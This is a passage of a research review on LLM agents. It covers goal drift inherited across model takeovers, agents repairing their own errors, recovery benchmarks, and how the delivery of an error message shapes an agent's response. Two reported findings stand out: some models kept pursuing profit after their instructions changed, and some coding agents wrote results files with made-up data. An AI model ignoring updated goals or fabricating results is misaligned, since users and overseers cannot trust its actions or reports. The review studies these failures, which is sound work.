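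Some of this drift has other explanations. When Menon and colleagues removed a sentence saying that the budget included stocks already held, GPT-5-mini also drifted, so ambiguous instructions can produce behavior that looks like drift. The simulation also sent an agent praise after it drifted, so a model that took over could reasonably infer that the fund's stakeholders approved. How reliably a model follows its system prompt does not explain the differences between models. In a separate test where the system prompt and a user message set opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than any model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the models that inherited drift most readily.

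Another of their experiments resembles the test of withdrawing an instruction mid-run. After each model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers edited the system prompt to set the emissions goal, without a message announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. As with an arm that carries on, these two models could have been committed to the old goal or could have been copying, in this case from their own earlier turns.

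The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to prioritize insured patients despite messages and deaths that pressed it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves fewer ways to go wrong than managing a portfolio. They ran each condition only five times in the emergency room, compared with ten times in the trading simulation.

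### How often agents repair their own errors

Agents make many mistakes of their own, besides those they inherit in a takeover. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 records of agents using websites, documents and spreadsheets. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every mark, identifying 1,403 errors in total. The study counted an error as repaired if the agent resolved it without outside help, even if the agent didn't finish the task. Agents repaired 725 of the errors (52%).

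| Agent's model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites only | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

GPT-5's rate is not comparable with the others because it worked on different tasks and its records contain no screenshots, which makes a repair harder to establish. The difference between the two Claude models is better supported. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%.

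Half of the repairs on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer, though the slowest took 78. In 172 of the 725 cases, the record never shows the agent recognizing the error. For example, an agent may flip between two product pages without learning anything new, then pick the right product. An agent can make such a repair by carrying on with the task as usual, so counting repairs does not reveal how often agents noticed an error.

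Repairing one error does not predict finishing the task. Among runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. The comparison is slightly biased against partial repair, because only runs with at least two errors can fall in that group, and their tasks were probably harder. The 60.0% rate also partly results from how the runs are grouped, since an unrepaired error may be what prevents completion.

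Agents that had repaired an error went on to repair 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier repair helps the agent with similar errors. But the explanation may be simpler: an agent that can fix a certain type of error once can probably fix it again, even if the earlier repair didn't help. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same agent on the same type of error with and without an earlier repair in its context.

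### Finishing the task and repairing it well

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) grades the quality of repairs. Its benchmark has 10,626 cases in which an agent is partway through a task that needs several tool calls, some of them in parallel. Each case contains at least one error, such as a wrong argument, a call that timed out, or a step that starts before the step it depends on. The model has to diagnose the problem and write a new plan. Another language model does most of the grading, and it gave the same grade as a human about 81% of the time. The table gives scores out of 100 for several of the models on the harder cases, where errors have spread over several rounds.

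| Model | Diagnosis | New plan | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8 | 41.6 | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 71.1 | 57.0 | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 47.2 | 93.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.1 | 26.7 | 91.4% |

All the models completed about nine tasks in ten, including Qwen3 8B, whose new plans were poor. A new plan scores lower when the agent changes steps that were fine, leaves part of the damage in place, or needs more rounds than necessary. An agent can still finish by trial and error, so the completion rate doesn't show how well it recovered. GPT-5.2 was the best at diagnosing errors but only middling at planning repairs, so a good diagnosis did not ensure a good repair. Errors that cause no visible failure, such as redundant calls, were among the hardest to diagnose.

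The benchmark also gives some evidence about imitation, which achieved little on its own. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 4,924 examples of good recovery, which raised its average score on the easier cases from 43.9 to 44.9. They then trained it to prefer the better of two responses to the same task, using 3,187 such pairs, and the score rose to 49.1. Measures that don't involve a language-model grader showed the same pattern. For instance, a measure of tool-use efficiency went from 20.4 to 21.3 and then to 26.2. The preference training followed the imitation and added new data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

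Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula for how well an agent recovers. Their *expected recovery regret* is the extra loss that an agent incurs when tools fail, compared with the best possible way of recovering. The loss counts failures and the cost of the text the agent reads and writes, and later steps count for less. (Their "recoverability" describes the agent, whereas in the theory of cloning it describes the task and the expert.) They predict the regret from two quantities that are easy to measure, the success rate $RR$ and the cost $C$ as a fraction of the highest cost observed:

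$$ES = \frac{RR}{1+0.5\,C}, \qquad \text{predicted regret} = \frac{1-ES}{1-0.9}$$

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs at a fifth of the highest cost has an $ES$ of 0.73 and a predicted regret of 2.7.

They report that the predictions came within 5% of the observed regret on four benchmarks, using open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It is hard to see how this can be true in every case. Because nobody knows the best possible way of recovering, they measure regret against the best method they tried. That method therefore has an observed regret of exactly zero, while the formula predicts a positive regret for any method that ever fails. The formula also predicts averages over many runs, not whether an agent will recover from a particular error.

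### The same error, delivered differently

An agent that uses tools learns of a failure only through text in its context. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether how this text arrives affects what the agent does next. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error, each requiring a different response. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the call. If the error names a wrong value, it should correct the value and retry. If access is forbidden, it should stop and tell the user. Testing all three is a good design because an agent that always retries does well on the first kind and fails on the last.

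An agent usually receives an error in the message that the tool returns. With errors presented this way, five of the first six models tested repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. The researchers then deleted the failed call and its result, and added a note to the user's earlier message saying that the call had failed and what the error was. The same five models then chose the right action almost every time. They could evidently respond to the error, but the original arrangement had kept them from doing so.

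Deleting the failed call made models less likely to stop when they should, especially the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a hopeless error in 95% of cases in the usual arrangement, but in only 2% when the failed call was deleted, even though the note advised telling the user. With Llama-3.1-8B, even adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again." had no effect in 60 attempts, but putting the note in a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60. Llama-3.3-70B stopped every time when the researchers kept the failed call and put the note in a new message.

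The software running the models gave identical output for identical input, so chance did not cause these differences. Woo and colleagues say the results point to the structure of the conversation but do not establish a mechanism inside the model. An agent pursuing the user's goal should respond much the same way wherever the error appears, unless the position carries information, as when a message from the user has more authority than one from a tool. How the error is delivered is therefore another confound for disturbance tests, since a model that fails to retry under one arrangement may retry under another.

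The researchers then built the new-message form into the software and tested it on public benchmarks. On ToolMaze, which deliberately makes tools fail, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state of longer tasks, showed no measurable gain, so correcting one decision did not reliably change how a long task ended.

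In another test, a coding agent using two sizes of Qwen3 worked on six small projects in which a data service refused access. With the new message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the smaller model reported the problem in 67% of its runs and the larger one in 50%, and in the remaining runs they wrote a results file with made-up data. The new message advised the agent to tell the user what had happened, so the improvement measures how well the agent follows advice given at the right moment, not whether it would have worked out the right response alone.
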